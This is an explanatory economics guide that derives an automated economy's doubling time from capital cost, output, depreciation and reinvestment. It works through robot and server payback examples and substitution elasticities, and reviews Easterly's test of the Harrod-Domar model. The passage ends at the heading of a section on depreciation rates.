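# How to convert capital cost, output and depreciation into the doubling time of an automated economy

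## The quantities involved and the equation that links them

In an automated economy, machines do all the work, including building more machines. Its doubling time is the number of years it would take to double its capital and output. Economists and AI researchers use it to express how fast the economy could grow if artificial intelligence and robots replaced human labour. The calculation needs four inputs: what the machines cost, what they produce in a year, how fast they wear out, and how much of their output goes into building more of them.

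Published doubling times range from days to decades. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot population would take about a year to double at first, and eventually days or weeks at its fastest. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) finds that the economy doubles about every year if it reinvests all its output, and every 20 months if it reinvests half. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows 15% a year by 2030, a pace that doubles it in five years. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects potential output (what the economy can sustain at normal employment) to grow 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036, a pace that doubles it in 39 years. The results vary this much because they differ in how much of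 the work machines do, what the price of a machine includes, how much of the output people consume, whether technology improves along the way, and whether a percentage is an annual or a continuous rate.

### Why workers limit growth today

An economy can build more machines if its people consume less, but that doesn't give it more workers. Binder writes that new factories would therefore have no one to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital.

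Adding machines without adding workers raises output by less and less. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard production function in which output is proportional to L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is the number of workers and K the stock of capital. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Doubling capital also doubles annual depreciation in dollars. If people keep investing a fixed share of output, replacing worn-out machines eventually absorbs all the investment and the capital stock stops growing.

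Lasting growth in such an economy has to come from more workers or from more output per worker. Technology that makes labour more productive has contributed about 2% a year to growth in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). In the data behind the Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), growth of the potential US labour force falls from 1.1% in 2024 to 0.04% in 2026 as population growth slows sharply, and growth of potential output falls with it, from over 2.5% to just below 1.5%.

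When machines can do a worker's job, investment can increase labour as well as capital. Erdil and Besiroglu call labour "accumulable" in this case. In their model, part of each year's investment buys AI workers at a fixed cost each, and the rest buys ordinary capital. The two stocks grow in step, so each new piece of equipment has an AI worker to operate it and returns do not diminish. Once the AI workers count as capital too, capital is the only input the economy has to increase.

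Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, reaches the same end point gradually, as automation increases. In that model, machines perform a fraction f of the economy's tasks, and f is also the exponent on capital. Doubling the capital stock raises output by 87% when f is 0.9 and by 100% when f is 1. The human bottleneck disappears only in the limit of full automation, and even then Latham-Proença adds the condition that no other input that people cannot reproduce, such as land, energy or materials, takes its place.

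### Defining the quantities

The *capital stock*, K, is the value of everything people have produced for repeated use in production. The *Glossary* (2016) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, gives the official definition as structures, equipment and intellectual property products, such as software, that last more than a year. In an automated economy, K also includes the robots and computers that have replaced workers. K should be valued at current cost, which is what the same assets would cost at today's prices and in their present condition, because we want to know how much output it takes to build another set.

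*Output*, Y, means value added per year. A firm's gross output is roughly its sales, and its value added is gross output minus intermediate inputs, which are the materials, energy and services that it buys and uses up. BEA illustrates the difference with a kayak maker who buys fibreglass, rubber and aluminium. If the kayaks sell for, say, $250,000 a year and the purchases come to $150,000, value added is $100,000. Adding up sales across firms would count the aluminium twice, once when the smelter sells it and again as part of the kayak, so a growth rate based on sales would be too high. Value added in the official accounts is still gross of depreciation, which means it does not subtract wear on equipment such as the kayak moulds. The growth equation below subtracts depreciation, so starting from a net figure would subtract it twice.

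*Output per unit of capital*, A, is Y divided by K. Its inverse is the capital-output ratio. If A is 0.5, a dollar of yearly output requires two dollars of capital. Trammell and Korinek interpret A more physically for an economy of self-reproducing machines, as the number of machines one machine can build per year. Under both interpretations A is a rate per year, so it can appear in a growth rate.

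A *worker-equivalent* is the amount of machinery that does as much work in a year as one human worker. It can be several machines or a fraction of one. People work about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a robot that matches human speed and runs almost continuously amounts to about four worker-equivalents. Binder's earlier, longer treatment, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, uses that ratio.

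The *capital cost per worker-equivalent*, c, is the money needed to build everything one worker-equivalent uses. Figures for it differ enormously according to what they include:

- Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of about $15,000 covers computing hardware and electricity, and leaves out robots.
- *Part 1* prices a robot body at $30,000 and a data-centre server, with its share of the building and power supply, at $425,000. Spread over four and 130 workers respectively, these come to about $11,000 per worker-equivalent. The factories and tools enter that model separately.
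- Erdil and Besiroglu also cite a total US capital stock of $70 trillion and 180 million workers, which works out at about $390,000 per worker for capital of every kind.

A growth rate based on $11,000 applies only if the factories where the robots work have already been built. If the economy must build the factories as well, c has to include their cost.

The *depreciation rate*, δ, is the share of the capital stock lost each year through wear, retirement or obsolescence. The *reinvested share*, s, is the fraction of output used to build or replace capital instead of being consumed. Replacement counts towards s, so a positive s does not guarantee growth. The *growth rate*, g, is the continuously compounded yearly rate at which capital and output grow, net of depreciation, and the *doubling time*, T, is how long they take to double at that rate.

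### The capital balance and the growth rate

Capital changes for two reasons: investment adds to it and depreciation takes away from it. Over a year,

change in capital = sY − δK.

This balance is bookkeeping and holds for any economy, automated or not. The step that needs full automation is the next one, Y = AK with A constant, which economists call the AK model. Substituting AK for Y gives

change in capital = sAK − δK = (sA − δ)K.

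The stock therefore grows by the same proportion however large it already is. Dividing by K leaves the growth rate:

g = sA − δ.

A quantity growing at a constant continuous rate g has multiplied by e^(gT) after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives gT = 0.693, hence

T = 0.693/g.

If sA only equals δ, the stock stays as it is and the doubling time is infinite. If sA is smaller, the stock shrinks.

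Machines with quite different productivity can produce the same g. Latham-Proença takes a benchmark of 18% a year from work by Korinek and Suh, whose model has A = 0.5 and δ = 0.10 and invests 56% of output in the long run, so g = 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. With a 25% investment share and 5% depreciation, the same 18% would require A = 0.92, which means capital nearly twice as productive. If a forecast reports only its growth rate, readers can't tell whether it assumes highly productive machines or a high saving rate.

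### Continuous and annual rates

The g in these formulas is a continuous rate, based on the assumption that growth compounds at every moment and new machines contribute as soon as they exist. Official statistics and most news reports use annual rates, which compare a year's output with the previous year's. Growth at a continuous rate of 18% raises output by 19.7% over a full year and doubles it in 0.693/0.18 = 3.85 years, whereas growth at an annual rate of 18% doubles it in 4.19 years.

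An annual rate r is equivalent to a continuous rate g = ln(1 + r), so the annual 18% becomes 0.166. The reverse conversion is r = e^g − 1. The distinction hardly matters at the growth rates of today's rich economies. A 2% rate gives a doubling time of about 35 years whether it is annual or continuous, with a difference of about four months. At 40%, the doubling time is 2.1 years if the rate is annual and 1.7 years if it is continuous.

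### A worked plant

In this example, a fully automated plant has $200,000 of capital per worker-equivalent, which covers the robots, computers, machine tools, building and power supply. Each worker-equivalent produces $100,000 of value added a year after running costs, and 10% of the capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year. So c = $200,000, A = $100,000 / $200,000 = 0.5 per year and δ = 0.10.

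The numbers are invented and round, but not outlandish. *Part 1* counts about $34 trillion of private plant and equipment and supporting public infrastructure in the United States, or about $190,000 for each of 180 million workers. The manufacturing figures that Forethought cites for 2022 imply an A of 0.48, though people still did much of the work.

Suppose that the plant's owners can exchange its output for more plant of the same kind at unchanged prices, and that new plant starts work at once. Depreciation is fixed at $20,000 a year per worker-equivalent, so the plant's growth rate depends on how much the owners reinvest.

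| Reinvested share, s | Investment | Depreciation | Net addition to $200,000 | g | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Half | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| A fifth | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | 0 | no growth |

The dollar figures are yearly rates for the plant at its starting size. With full reinvestment, the plant is worth about $298,000 after twelve months, not $280,000, because machines built early in the year add to output later that year.

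Halving the reinvested share cuts growth by more than half, from 0.40 to 0.15, because depreciation is still $20,000. For the same reason, an error in δ changes the doubling time more when s is low. Raising depreciation from 10% to 15% lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.0 years if the owners reinvest everything, and from 4.6 to 6.9 years if they reinvest half.

The break-even share, the fraction of output that must be reinvested just to replace worn-out machines, is δ/A. Here it is 0.10/0.5, or 20%, which is about the share that Americans reinvest now, on Binder's figure. An economy made up of such plants would have no shortage of workers, but if its people kept consuming 80% of its output, it would only replace the machines that wore out each year, without adding any.

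## Turning one machine's payback period into a growth rate

The formula g = sA − δ works for a single kind of machine as well as for an economy, provided the owners spend its earnings on more machines of the same kind. Let one machine cost c, earn v a year and need o a year in running costs. A fleet of N machines then brings in N(v − o) a year. If the owners reinvest a share s of that, they buy sN(v − o)/c new machines a year, while δN of the old ones wear out. Dividing the difference by N gives the fleet's growth rate:

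g = s(v − o)/c − δ.

The payback period, P, is c/(v − o), so the formula simplifies to g = s/P − δ. The automated plant in the earlier example pays back in two years. If its owners reinvest everything and 10% of the plant wears out each year, it grows at 1/2 − 0.10 = 0.40, or 40% a year, as before. A fleet grows only if its machines pay back in less than s/δ years. At 10% wear, that limit is ten years if the owners reinvest everything and five if they reinvest half.

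Running costs, o, are whatever the machine uses up or hires to work, such as electricity, repairs, rented computing and the wages of anyone who supervises it. For a machine that makes goods, v is sales minus the cost of materials. The purchase price and wear don't belong in o, because c and δ already cover them. Interest is a cost to an owner who has borrowed, but it uses up no output. It transfers output to a lender, who may reinvest or consume it, so in a calculation for a whole economy it affects s, not o.

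The formula also treats wear as a steady percentage, whereas many machines work for a fixed number of years and then stop. And it holds v constant, although wages would probably fall if millions of machines competed for the same jobs.

### Payback period and doubling time

If machines don't wear out and all their earnings are reinvested, the growth rate is g = 1/P and the doubling time is 0.693 × P, where P is the payback period. A fleet whose machines pay back in ten months therefore doubles in about seven. The doubling time is shorter than the payback period because the first added machines start earning before the original ones have paid for themselves.

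This assumes that the owners can add capacity in small amounts. If the owner of a single machine has to save up for a whole copy, the second machine arrives after one payback period. Saving the income from both machines for another payback period then buys two more, so each doubling takes the full P.

When machines pool their income, their doubling time falls from the full payback period, P, towards a limit of 0.69 P. Two machines can buy a third after P/2, and the three can buy a fourth P/3 later, so they double in 0.83 P. Ten machines take 0.72 P and a hundred take 0.70 P. The full payback period is the right doubling time only for a machine on its own, or for something that is useless until it is complete, such as a self-contained factory that copies itself as a unit.

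Wear lengthens the doubling time and can make it longer than the payback period, P. With full reinvestment, this happens when P exceeds about 0.31/δ, where δ is the annual depreciation rate. For equipment that loses 15% of its value annually, that threshold is about two years.

### A $30,000 robot and a $425,000 server

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a $30,000 humanoid robot works all 8,760 hours of the year and earns $30 an hour, the wage of the worker it replaces. It earns $262,800 a year, which Binder rounds to $260,000, and so pays for itself in six weeks.

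A six-week payback period gives 1/P = 8.7 a year. *Part 1* puts the depreciation of equipment at 10–20% a year, and subtracting the midpoint, 15%, leaves a growth rate of 8.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.693/8.5 = 0.081 years, or 30 days. Depreciation accounts for only half a day of that, because a robot earns its price almost nine times a year and loses only 15% of its value.

At such speeds the difference between pooled and separate saving becomes very large. Ignoring wear, a hundred robots become about 580,000 in a year if their owners pool the earnings and reinvest them continuously. Saving each robot's earnings separately until they cover the price of a copy would allow only eight doublings in the year, for a total of 25,600 robots.

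The six-week payback period assumes that someone pays for every hour of the year. In the August article, Binder describes the same robot as working around the clock in place of "a single human worker", but a robot working those hours does the work of more than four. A robot that did only one 2,000-hour job would earn $60,000 a year and take six months to pay back its cost.

The second machine in *Part 1* is the $425,000 server. Its hardware, which includes eight AI chips, accounts for about $275,000 of that and can do about 30 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a million billion calculations per second). Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that one petaFLOP/s is plausibly enough to match a human brain. People work less than a quarter of the year's hours, so replacing one worker takes 0.23 petaFLOP/s on average, and the server replaces about 130 workers. At $70,000 each, those workers would have cost $9.1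 million a year. The server therefore pays for itself in 17 days, and a stock of such servers would double in 12 days.

The main text of *Part 1* gives the server's payback period as about a week, which doesn't follow from these figures. A one-week payback would require the average replaced worker to cost about $170,000 a year. Both estimates of the server's payback are far less certain than the robot's, because the plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the server would replace 1.3 workers and take 4.7 years to pay back.

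The choice of v matters just as much. *Part 1* also reports that such a server earns about $140,000 a year on today's rental market, at $2.50 per chip-hour with 80% of the hours sold. At that price, payback takes three years before operating expenses. These take about 45% of a data centre's revenue, and deducting them lengthens payback to 5.5 years. This is much longer than 17 days because it is based on what customers pay to run today's AI, rather than the wages saved by AI that can do any job.

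The robot also needs a share of a server, since its $30,000 body contains no AI computer. That share can be counted as a running cost. At today's rental prices, computing for four worker-equivalents costs about $4,300 a year, and *Part 1* implies about $400 more for the robot's electricity. Setting o to $4,700 lengthens payback by less than a day.

If the robots' owners have to build the servers, the doubling time rises from four weeks to six. One server supports about 32 robots, so each robot's share of the cost is $13,000, which raises c to $43,000 and the payback period to almost nine weeks. Renting looks cheaper because the rent recovers the server's cost over three years, during which the robots would double more than 30 times. But somebody has to build a server for every 32 new robots, whoever owns it, so a growth calculation should include the servers' cost in c.

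### Hours, speed, supervision and maintenance

A robot's yearly earnings equal its working hours times a human's hourly wage times its speed relative to a human. If the robot has no running costs, halving either its hours or its speed doubles the payback period.

A machine can't work all 8,760 hours in a year, because it needs repairs and has gaps between jobs. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the Walker S2 humanoid made by the Chinese company UBTech swaps its own batteries and can operate almost continuously. Employers may choose to run robots for fewer hours. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a humanoid deployment at a car plant in South Carolina that ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, or about 2,600 hours in a full year. The deployment logged just over 1,250 hours in 11 months, partly because the robots had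 to be tested before the full schedule began.

Speed varies more than working hours do. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. They add that a 20-hour working day makes up for this. It gives the robot 7,300 hours a year against an employee's 2,000, which offsets being 3.65 times slower, but a robot ten times slower would still do little more than a third of one person's work. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) reports UBTech's own estimate that its latest machines are 30–50% as productive as humans, and only at certain tasks. At that productivity, the $30,000 robot would take 12 to 20 weeks to pay for itself, even if it never stopped working.

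On some narrow tasks the gap has almost closed. Rivière and Denain describe a Figure robot that sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports a later contest in which the company's newer model sorted 12,732 packages in ten hours and a human intern sorted 12,924. Such a robot does work worth nearly a full human wage while there are packages to sort, but it produces nothing when the warehouse needs other work done, so its speed at one task overstates v for a job made up of many.

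The table starts with the robot in *Part 1* and makes the assumptions less favorable one step at a time. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last row replaces the 20-hour day with the BMW shift pattern. The illustrative running costs are one supervisor at $30 an hour for every ten robots and $6,000 a year for maintenance, which is a fifth of the purchase price. All rows assume full reinvestment and 15% depreciation, and leave out computing.

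| Change | Earnings, v | Running costs, o | Payback | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour of the year at human speed | $262,800 | $0 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 20 hours a day | $219,000 | $0 | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| A third of human speed | $73,000 | $0 | 21 weeks | 16 weeks |
| One supervisor per ten robots | $73,000 | $21,900 | 31 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Maintenance | $73,000 | $27,900 | 35 weeks | 27 weeks |
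| Ten-hour weekday shifts | $26,000 | $13,800 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years |

A robot working at a third of human speed earns a third as much per hour, but its hourly running costs stay the same, so they take up three times the share of its earnings. Supervision at $3 an hour takes a tenth of what a robot earns at human speed, but three-tenths of what it earns at a third of that speed. At a tenth of human speed, ten robots do the work of one person and need one person to supervise them, so they never pay back.

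Human supervision also limits growth in a way that its price doesn't capture. If every ten robots need a human supervisor, the fleet can keep doubling only if the number of supervisors doubles with it, and the economy is short of workers again. Figure's goal at BMW was that no one should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift. An economy that grows by building its own workforce must meet that goal nearly everywhere or have AI do the supervising.

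In the last row, the robot earns $12,200 a year after running costs and loses $4,500 of its value to wear. This loss makes the doubling time longer than the payback period, whereas in the first row the same $4,500 has little effect.

### Why the economy doubles more slowly than its robots

In the single-machine formula, halving the price of a robot halves its payback period and roughly doubles the growth rate. As the price approaches zero, the growth rate rises without limit. Forethought uses this reasoning when it writes that robots "twice as easy to make" would double the growth rate.

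*Part 1* finds a much lower growth rate for the whole economy. It uses what 398 US industries buy from one another and how much capital each one uses to calculate the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvests all its output. If factories keep their current hours and robots and AI are free, the economy grows at 0.61 a year and doubles in 1.1 years. Including the cost of $30,000 robots and the servers to run them lowers the rate to 0.56 and raises the doubling time to 1.2 years. The rate calculated for the robot alone, 8.5 a year, is 15 times that of the economy that would have to build it.

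If a robot costs ten times as much, its payback period rises from 6 weeks to 60 and its own growth rate falls by more than 90%. But when *Part 1* multiplies both robot prices and computing needs by ten, the economy's growth rate falls by only about 40%, to 0.33, and the economy doubles in 2.1 years. This nearly doubles the doubling time, so Binder's later claim that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly is too strong, but the effect is still far smaller than the single-machine formula predicts.

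The discrepancy comes from the $30 hourly wage. An employer pays that for labour in a workplace that already has a building, machine tools, vehicles and a power supply. The first robots can take over workers' places there, but later ones need new workplaces, and the payback calculation leaves out the cost of building them. It also assumes that a robot's earnings can always buy another robot at the same price, although more robots require more metal, motors and electronics, and eventually more mines and factories to produce them.

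In the fastest-growing economy that *Part 1* finds, making robots accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, while construction accounts for 19.5% and machinery for 17.1%. Robots and computing come to $11,000 per worker-equivalent, compared with $190,000 of plant, equipment and infrastructure per US worker, so almost all of the capital would still have to be built even if the robots were free.

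## From one machine to the whole capital stock

Robots need factories to work in, and factories need buildings, machine tools and power, so calculating A for a whole economy means counting all of this capital. The simplest method assumes *fixed proportions*, meaning that firms keep the plant they have today and replace each employee with machines that do the same work.

Take a factory that produces $1 million of value added a year. It has $2 million of ordinary capital, meaning everything except robots and AI computers. Its employees earn $70,000 each and $600,000 in total. The robots and computing needed to do one employee's work, which we call a machine worker, cost $10,500, so 15 cents of capital replaces a dollar of yearly wages. Replacing the whole workforce costs $90,000. The factory then has $2.09 million of capital and still produces $1 million a year, so A is 1/2.09, or 0.48.

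The general formula is

1/A = k + λm,

where k is the ordinary capital per dollar of yearly output, λ is the labour share (the fraction of value added that goes to workers) and m is the robot and computing capital per dollar of yearly wages replaced. For this factory, 1/A = 2 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 2.09.

With no running costs, m is also the machine worker's payback period in years, here about eight weeks. If production needed no ordinary capital and wages took up all output, 1/A would equal that payback period and A would be 6.7, as in the single-machine formula. A is only 0.48 mainly because the factory also needs $2 million of ordinary capital.

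If machine workers cost ten times as much, or $105,000 each, replacing the workforce costs $900,000. The factory's capital rises to $2.9 million and A falls to 0.34. With full reinvestment and 10% depreciation, the doubling time rises from 1.8 to 2.8 years. If the owners reinvest only half the output, it rises from 5.0 to 9.6 years. Making machine workers cheaper has little effect, because at $10,500 each they account for only 4% of the capital. If they were free, A would be 0.50 and the doubling time with full reinvestment would fall only to 1.7 years.

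Deciding which buildings to count in k can change a forecast more than a tenfold error in the price of robots. Dividing *Part 1*'s $34 trillion of plant, equipment and infrastructure by the $20 trillion of yearly US output that Erdil and Besiroglu use gives a k of 1.7. Their $70 trillion for the total capital stock, which includes homes, gives 3.5. With machine workers at $10,500, a k of 1.7 gives an A of 0.56 and a doubling time of 1.5 years, while a k of 3.5 gives an A of 0.28 and a doubling time of 3.9 years.

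### When firms can use more labour and less equipment

Fixed proportions don't allow for producers using more machine labour when it becomes cheap. A factory could run its machine tools all night, or have robots repair old equipment instead of replacing it. Binder expects changes in production methods to make an automated economy grow considerably faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* models several such changes, including more labour-intensive production, cheaper, shorter-lived buildings and equipment, and removing capital that exists only to accommodate human workers.

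A Cobb-Douglas production function, the type that Erdil and Besiroglu use, allows for this kind of substitution. Let M be the number of machine workers, F the value of ordinary capital, and c the cost of one machine worker, covering only robots and computing. Output is

Y = B × M^(1−α) × F^α,

where B is a constant and α is the exponent on ordinary capital. Total capital is K = F + cM. Output is highest when ordinary capital makes up a share α of the total and machine workers make up the rest. Substituting F = αK and M = (1 − α)K/c gives

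Y = [B × α^α × (1 − α)^(1−α) × c^−(1−α)] × K.

The bracket contains only constants, so it equals A, and the economy still follows the AK model. Trammell and Korinek derive the same relationship in terms of 1/c, the amount of labour that a unit of robot capital provides. If α is 0.4, multiplying c by ten multiplies A by 10^−0.6, or about 0.25.

To compare this with fixed proportions, we can choose B so that the function reproduces the factory before automation. A is then 1.64 with machine workers at $10,500 and 0.41 at $105,000. Both values are higher than under fixed proportions, because firms can keep today's mix of labour and equipment or choose a better one. The tenfold price rise lowers A more in the Cobb-Douglas economy because machine workers make up 60% of the capital stock at any price, whereas with fixed proportions their share starts at 4%. A 1% rise in their price lowers A by roughly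 1% times their share.

Economists describe the cases in between with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of equipment to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is zero for fixed proportions and one for Cobb-Douglas. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US estimates that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, and Trammell and Korinek also put today's value at no more than one. The table applies these values to the factory, with full reinvestment and 10% depreciation.

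| Elasticity | Machine workers' share of capital at $10,500 each | A at $10,500 | Doubling time | A at $105,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 4% | 0.48 | 1.8 years | 0.34 | 2.8 years |
| 0.45 | 18% | 0.74 | 1.1 years | 0.37 | 2.5 years |
| 0.87 | 49% | 1.35 | 7 months | 0.40 | 2.3 years |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 60% | 1.64 | 5 months | 0.41 | 2.2 years |

The elasticity changes the doubling time fourfold when machine workers are cheap, but it hardly matters when they are expensive. At $350,000 each, it wouldn't matter at all, because a machine that replaces a $70,000 employee would pay back in five years, as does the factory's ordinary capital, which earns $400,000 a year on $2 million. Firms would then have no reason to change the mix, and every row would give an A of 0.20. At $10,500, a thirty-third of that price, the best mix is very different from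 today's.

Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast depends heavily on this. With their labour exponent of 0.7 and their $15,000 AI worker, A is about 1.5, and growth reaches 0.3 a year, their threshold for explosive growth, when the economy reinvests a fifth of its output. With fixed proportions, the same inputs give an A of 0.28, so growth stays below the threshold even if the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out.

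The Cobb-Douglas result requires an extreme change in production methods. US workers today have about $390,000 of capital each, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's automated economy the best mix is about $6,400 of ordinary capital per AI worker, less than the price of a forklift truck. More robots can keep a machine tool busy for longer, but an aluminium smelter needs its furnaces and power supply however many robots tend it. Nobody has observed how firms respond to a thirtyfold fall in the price of labour, so elasticities from today's economy are weak evidence about an automated one. For heavy industry, power generation and chip making, the upper rows of the table seem more realistic than the lower ones.

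### The AK model before AI

Economists were calculating growth from investment long before anyone applied the method to AI. Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 modeled a country's growth rate as the share of output it invests multiplied by its output per unit of capital, which corresponds to sA. Easterly (1999) points out in *The Ghost of Financing Gap* that Domar was writing about recessions in the United States and assumed high unemployment, so idle workers were available to operate new machines.

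Arthur Lewis extended the idea to poor countries in 1954 by assuming they had surplus rural labour. Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout developed it into a planning model in 1966, and the World Bank put a version on its computers in 1971. By then academic economists had largely moved to Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which labour is scarce and returns to capital diminish. In that model a higher saving rate raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

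In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 1991), Rebelo returned to a linear relationship between capital and output. Capital in the model includes people's skills as well as machines, so investment includes education. One sector uses capital alone to make more capital, and another combines capital with land to make consumer goods. If the economy puts all its capital into the first sector, capital grows at A − δ, the fastest rate possible. More land raises the level of consumption but not the growth rate.

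Growth can continue indefinitely in this model as long as the economy can produce a "core" of capital goods without using land or any other input in fixed supply, directly or indirectly. It is enough that doubling all the inputs to each good doubles its output, even if output is not linear in any one input.

Rebelo notes that economists usually dismissed the one-sector version because labour seemed to play no part in it. Leaving out labour is a serious defect in a model of today's economy, but it accurately describes a fully automated one. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) took models built to explain the past century's steady growth and let capital substitute for labour. Most then predicted explosive growth, because more capital produced more output, which was reinvested in more capital.

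Trammell and Korinek work through the simplest case, where machines and people are perfect substitutes and output is Y = AK + BL. The human contribution, BL, stays the same size while AK keeps growing, so labour's share of output falls towards zero and the economy's growth rate approaches that of the AK model.

The model can also apply to part of an economy. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build all the capital goods but consumer goods still require people. If capital grows at 40% a year and has an exponent of 0.4 in the production function for consumer goods, consumption grows at 16%. Capital then doubles every 1.7 years and consumption every 4.3, so a forecaster has to specify which of the two is doubling.

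### Two routes to 18% growth

Latham-Proença, in the August 2026 technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports having no credible estimate of A for an automated capital stock. That stock would include robots, data centres, power systems, factories, mines, logistics networks and the machinery needed to reproduce them. Latham-Proença therefore uses Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18% rather than calculating one from separate estimates of s, A and δ, and also tries rates from 10% to 30%. With continuous growth, a 10% rate gives a doubling time of 6.9 years and a 30% rate gives 2.3 years.

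Korinek and Suh's values (an A of 0.5, 56% invested and 10% depreciation) and Latham-Proença's alternative (0.92, 25% and 5%) both give annual growth of 18%, but only because their differences cancel out. Combining the higher A and investment share with the lower depreciation rate gives 47% growth and a doubling time of 1.5 years. The opposite combination gives 2.5% growth and a doubling time of 28 years.

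Both values of A are compatible with the factory example. Fixed proportions give an A of 0.5 if robots are free. If machine workers cost $10,500, an A of 0.92 requires an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, well within the range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. Binder, who also works at Coefficient Giving, avoids choosing an elasticity by assuming that the automated economy keeps the production methods of 2017. The resulting calculation therefore doesn't estimate how much those methods would change.

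### Easterly's test

Development agencies used Harrod and Domar's equation for decades to forecast growth in poor countries. Easterly, then an economist at the World Bank, checked how well it had worked. When he wrote, more than 90% of the Bank's country economists still used some version of it. They chose a growth target, calculated the investment it required, and looked for aid to cover whatever domestic saving and private finance could not.

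The calculation relied on the *incremental capital-output ratio*, or ICOR, which is the investment share of GDP divided by the growth rate. With an ICOR of 3.5, growth of 7% requires investment of 24.5% of GDP. The ICOR plays the same role as 1/A but also accounts for depreciation. An economy with an A of 0.5 that invests 30% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year grows at 10%, so its ICOR is 3 even though 1/A is 2.

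Easterly tested the two links in this chain separately. If aid fills a gap in investment, each extra dollar of aid should raise investment by at least a dollar. Among 88 aid recipients from 1965 to 1995, he found a statistically significant effect of that size in only six, and two of those, Hong Kong and China, had received very little aid. In 53 of the 88, investment tended to fall when aid rose.

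For the second link, Easterly compared each country's growth with its investment share in the previous year. The sample covered 138 countries between 1950 and 1992, with a median of 36 observations per country. The relationship was positive in 77 countries but statistically significant in only 11. To pass, it also had to be proportional, as in the model, and imply a plausible ICOR of between 2 and 5. Only Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia met all these conditions. Of these, only Tunisia also passed the test of the first link, and Easterly notes that one success among 138 countries could easily be chance.

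Some economists defended the model by arguing that investment was necessary for growth even if it wasn't sufficient. Easterly tested this on periods when growth reached 7% or more. At an ICOR of 3.5, only 9% of the one-year episodes and 11% of the four-year ones followed as much investment as the model required.

Easterly also calculated how fast each aid recipient would have grown if all its aid had been invested and the ICOR had been 3.5. Zambia would have become an industrialised country, but it remained one of the poorest in the world. Hong Kong, Singapore and Thailand grew much faster than predicted. Across all recipients, the correlation between predicted and actual growth was slightly negative.

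These results damage the model as the agencies used it, but do less damage to the idea that investment drives growth over decades. Easterly limits the conclusions to the short run and cites other research that found a robust long-run relationship. Harvests and export prices also affect a single year's growth, which makes the effect of investment hard to detect in 36 observations. And aid often rises because of a drought or other disaster that also reduces investment. The projections for Zambia and the other recipients cover about three decades, so yearly noise can't explain their failure. But the projections assume that aid becomes investment, and in Zambia investment fell as aid rose.

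Easterly's theoretical objection is harder to dismiss. In Solow's model, an economy that invests 24% of its output and grows at 3% has an ICOR of 8. If it permanently doubles its investment share, growth rises for a while and then returns to 3%, so its ICOR ends up at 16. Because the ICOR changes with the investment share, it isn't a property of the machines, and we can't use past ICORs to infer what A would be in an automated economy.

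### How far automation answers the objection

The usual reply is that poor countries lacked the skilled labour to use new capital. Easterly's own account of the theory supports this, since physical capital has diminishing returns if human capital stays the same. A country that buys machines without gaining engineers, mechanics and managers gets less from each additional machine. Lewis's surplus farm workers couldn't fill those jobs without training.

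Full automation would remove this cause of diminishing returns, because investment could also buy machines that do the engineer's work. However, Easterly's regressions show only that growth didn't follow investment as predicted, and they don't identify a shortage of skills as the reason. Other economists pointed to countries that had invested heavily and still grown slowly, and blamed distorted prices, which full automation would not correct.

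Automation also doesn't explain why so much aid failed to become investment. That depends on s, which reflects what governments and owners choose to do with their income. Owners of automated factories may have stronger reasons to reinvest than aid recipients did, but we can't conclude from the growth equation that they will.

Latham-Proença lists other obstacles that poor countries would face: expensive finance, scarce foreign exchange, tariffs, unreliable power, missing engineers and incompatible equipment. AI could supply the engineers but not the foreign exchange. The note's central scenario implies that machines cost about ten times as much relative to labour in poorer countries as in the leading economies. In the factory example, this is like raising the price of machine workers from $10,500 to $105,000, which lowers A from 0.48 to 0.34 under fixed proportions. Unreliable power could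 do more harm. If power cuts stopped the factory and its robots half the time, A would fall from 0.48 to 0.24, and the doubling time with full reinvestment would rise from 1.8 to 5.0 years.

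## Choosing a depreciation rate and a write-off period

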